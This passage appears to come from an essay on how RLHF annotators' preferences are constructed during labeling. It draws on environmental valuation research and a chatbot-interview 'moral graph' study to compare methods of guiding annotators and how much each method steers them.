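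The argument that annotators' judgments can serve as ground truth because RLHF produces good chatbots is weaker where a wrong answer hurts someone. A chatbot can be useful to nearly everybody and still withhold survival figures from the few who needed them that day. The evidence of usefulness can also be circular, as it was when OpenAI tested its GPT-4o update with the same kind of ratings it had trained on. And a chatbot can work well even if the judgments it was trained on aren't true. RLHF's success is a reason to keep using the data, but it doesn't justify scoring the next model as wrong whenever it disagrees with an annotator about the diagnosis.

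### Helping people decide before they judge

If people haven't decided what they want, someone could help them decide before recording an answer. Psychologists proposed this in the early 1990s for surveys that put prices on clean water and wildlife, partly to work out what polluters should pay. The answers varied with how economists asked the questions.

Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, argued that people have strong values about environmental resources but don't hold them in dollars. They cited an experiment in which two groups compared the social cost of deaths from 34 causes with a standard loss, which was $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for the other. On average, the first group put an alcohol-related death at 0.91 times the standard and the second at 0.89 times, or $910,000 and $8,900. The groups agreed closely on which deaths were worse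 (correlation 0.94), but their dollar values differed about a hundredfold.

Similarly, an annotator may be sure that a third sentence of sympathy adds less than the first, but have no idea how many facts a sentence of sympathy is worth.

Gregory and colleagues also mention a survey on air quality in which 35% of people refused to name a price or said zero, although they reported strong values on other scales. Likewise, if developers add a "no opinion" button, some annotators who click it will have no view, and others will care a great deal but be unable to answer in the form the developers want.

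Their proposal was that survey designers should work as architects, building a value with the respondent, and not as archaeologists digging for one. It has four steps:

1. Three to ten groups, each of three to seven people with a shared stake in the outcome, list everything that matters to them. For a polluted lake, this might include scenery, health, fishing jobs and genetic diversity.
2. They score each item from 0 to 100 over a stated range, such as the number of dead fish per acre of beach, and say how much the items matter relative to each other. The analyst checks for consistency. Someone who says that health matters twice as much as scenery, and scenery four times as much as jobs, should agree that health matters eight times as much as jobs.
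3. The analyst adds up the weighted scores and converts the total into dollars, using an item whose price people know.
4. The analyst changes the scores and weights to see which ones affect the total most, and goes back to the groups about those.

The method uses fewer than 100 people, compared with hundreds or thousands in an ordinary survey. Gregory and colleagues knew of nobody who had used it to value the environment, so they proposed a design without results. A developer could adapt it by having annotators discuss how much information and comfort each matter, and over what range, before seeing any replies. The annotators' weights might still depend on the procedure, as Tversky and colleagues found when they compared choosing with matching.

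Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, called for a "building code", or guidelines for avoiding faults when people construct preferences during measurement, and said it should depend on whether the purpose is prediction or design. A company that wants to predict which chatbot people will buy should let them choose as hastily as they do in real life, but it has no reason to copy that haste when deciding how its chatbot should answer frightened people.

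*Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* describes a procedure that led people to think more deliberatively before they set their weights. The weights appeared to be free of the usual tendency to overweight the most important feature when choosing. This is encouraging, but the test involved only two managers of oyster habitats, so it shows little more than that the procedure can be carried out.

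### Interviews with a chatbot

In a much larger trial, which concerned AI itself, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024, *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*) had a chatbot interview a representative sample of 500 Americans about how an AI should answer three deliberately divisive requests, including one for advice about abortion. The chatbot asked participants what they would pay attention to in such a situation and wrote up their answers as a *values card*. The card left out anything that mattered only as a means to something else. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend wants it to be open and to allow for intimacy, but only intimacy would go on the card.

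Participants then compared cards and said which value was wiser in that situation. Klingefjord and colleagues count one value as wiser than another if a person who learns to choose by the first no longer needs the second, because the first makes clear what mattered about the second or balances it against something else. For the message about the diagnosis, "notice what the person is ready to hear" might be wiser in this sense than either "inform" or "console". The comparisons form a *moral graph*, which the researchers propose as a training target.

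Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value hadn't come out as the wisest. People also said they left with a better idea of what mattered to them. Values held by women who had sought advice about abortion often rose to the top, although nobody had labeled these women as experts. This bears on standing, because the process gave more influence to people who had lived through the situation.

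These figures measure approval. A person may approve of a card because it states what she has just decided, or because a fluent chatbot has presented her with something appealing, and she would probably call both experiences clarifying. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to check whether she later applied the card to new cases without the chatbot. The project also did not train a model on the graph, so it can't show that the extra work leads to better replies.

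Groups can also decide together, but they sometimes agree without deciding anything. In Collective Constitutional AI, members of the public submit and vote on principles for a chatbot, and those with broad support go into its written constitution. Klingefjord and colleagues complain that this produced statements such as that the AI should always do the right thing. Nearly everyone can vote for that, but it doesn't help anyone choose between replies A and B. Gregory and colleagues were somewhat more hopeful about groups that work through weights item by item, citing a 1975 study in which this seemed to reduce disagreement between polarized groups.

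Written reasons could also help if annotators record them while deciding and someone later holds them to what they wrote. An annotator who writes "people in shock can't take in numbers" is committed to a different answer for someone who is no longer in shock. Many of the reasons in Wu's experiment were just "good response", which doesn't commit the annotator to any particular answer in another case.

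### Steering by the guide

Someone who helps people decide can also lead them to a particular decision. Gregory and colleagues admit that "every value elicitation method affects the values being elicited." In their fourth step, the analyst may go back to a group and ask whether it could accept small changes that would bring its total closer to those of the other groups.

The chatbot interviews raise the same worry. According to Edelman and colleagues, three of whom designed the method, some participants at first wanted the AI to tell the girl who asked about abortion not to do it, as the Bible says. On reflection, they paid attention to things like opportunities for her to consult trusted mentors. Perhaps they had cared about this all along, or perhaps they decided it once they thought about it. But a participant could also believe, after any amount of reflection, that abortion is wrong and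 that the AI should say so. The method filters out such views as ideology or mere preference, so the 89% who found the result fair were judging a process that excluded some views.

One defense of guidance is that ordinary comparisons aren't neutral either. Nobody can ask about every possible pair of replies, so someone has to choose which pairs to show, and Edelman and colleagues point out that this choice already reflects a view about what matters. The wording and order of the items also influence the answers. Gregory and colleagues stress that their guided process, unlike an annotator's click, at least leaves a record of what people considered, which critics can inspect.

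So it makes more sense to compare how much each method steers annotators than to look for one that doesn't. A researcher could randomize which guide annotators get and, on a plain labeling form, the order of the items. The method that determined fewer of the answers would leave more of the decision to the annotators. For example, if the choice of guide determined the answer for 10 annotators in 100 and the order of items determined it for 50, the guides would be better. The guides would have to come from people who disagree with each other, because two guides written by the same company could lead everyone to the same answer and appear to have no influence. Even then, the test would detect only influence that differs between guides, and Edelman and colleagues list distinguishing real moral assistance from subtle manipulation as an open problem.

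The guide also decides what to leave out. Gregory and colleagues wanted to exclude irrelevant considerations, such as anger at the company that polluted the lake, and they could cite a law that made blame irrelevant to the size of the damages. No law establishes whether a frightened person's comfort is relevant to a medical answer, so whoever writes the interview would have to decide that before annotation begins.
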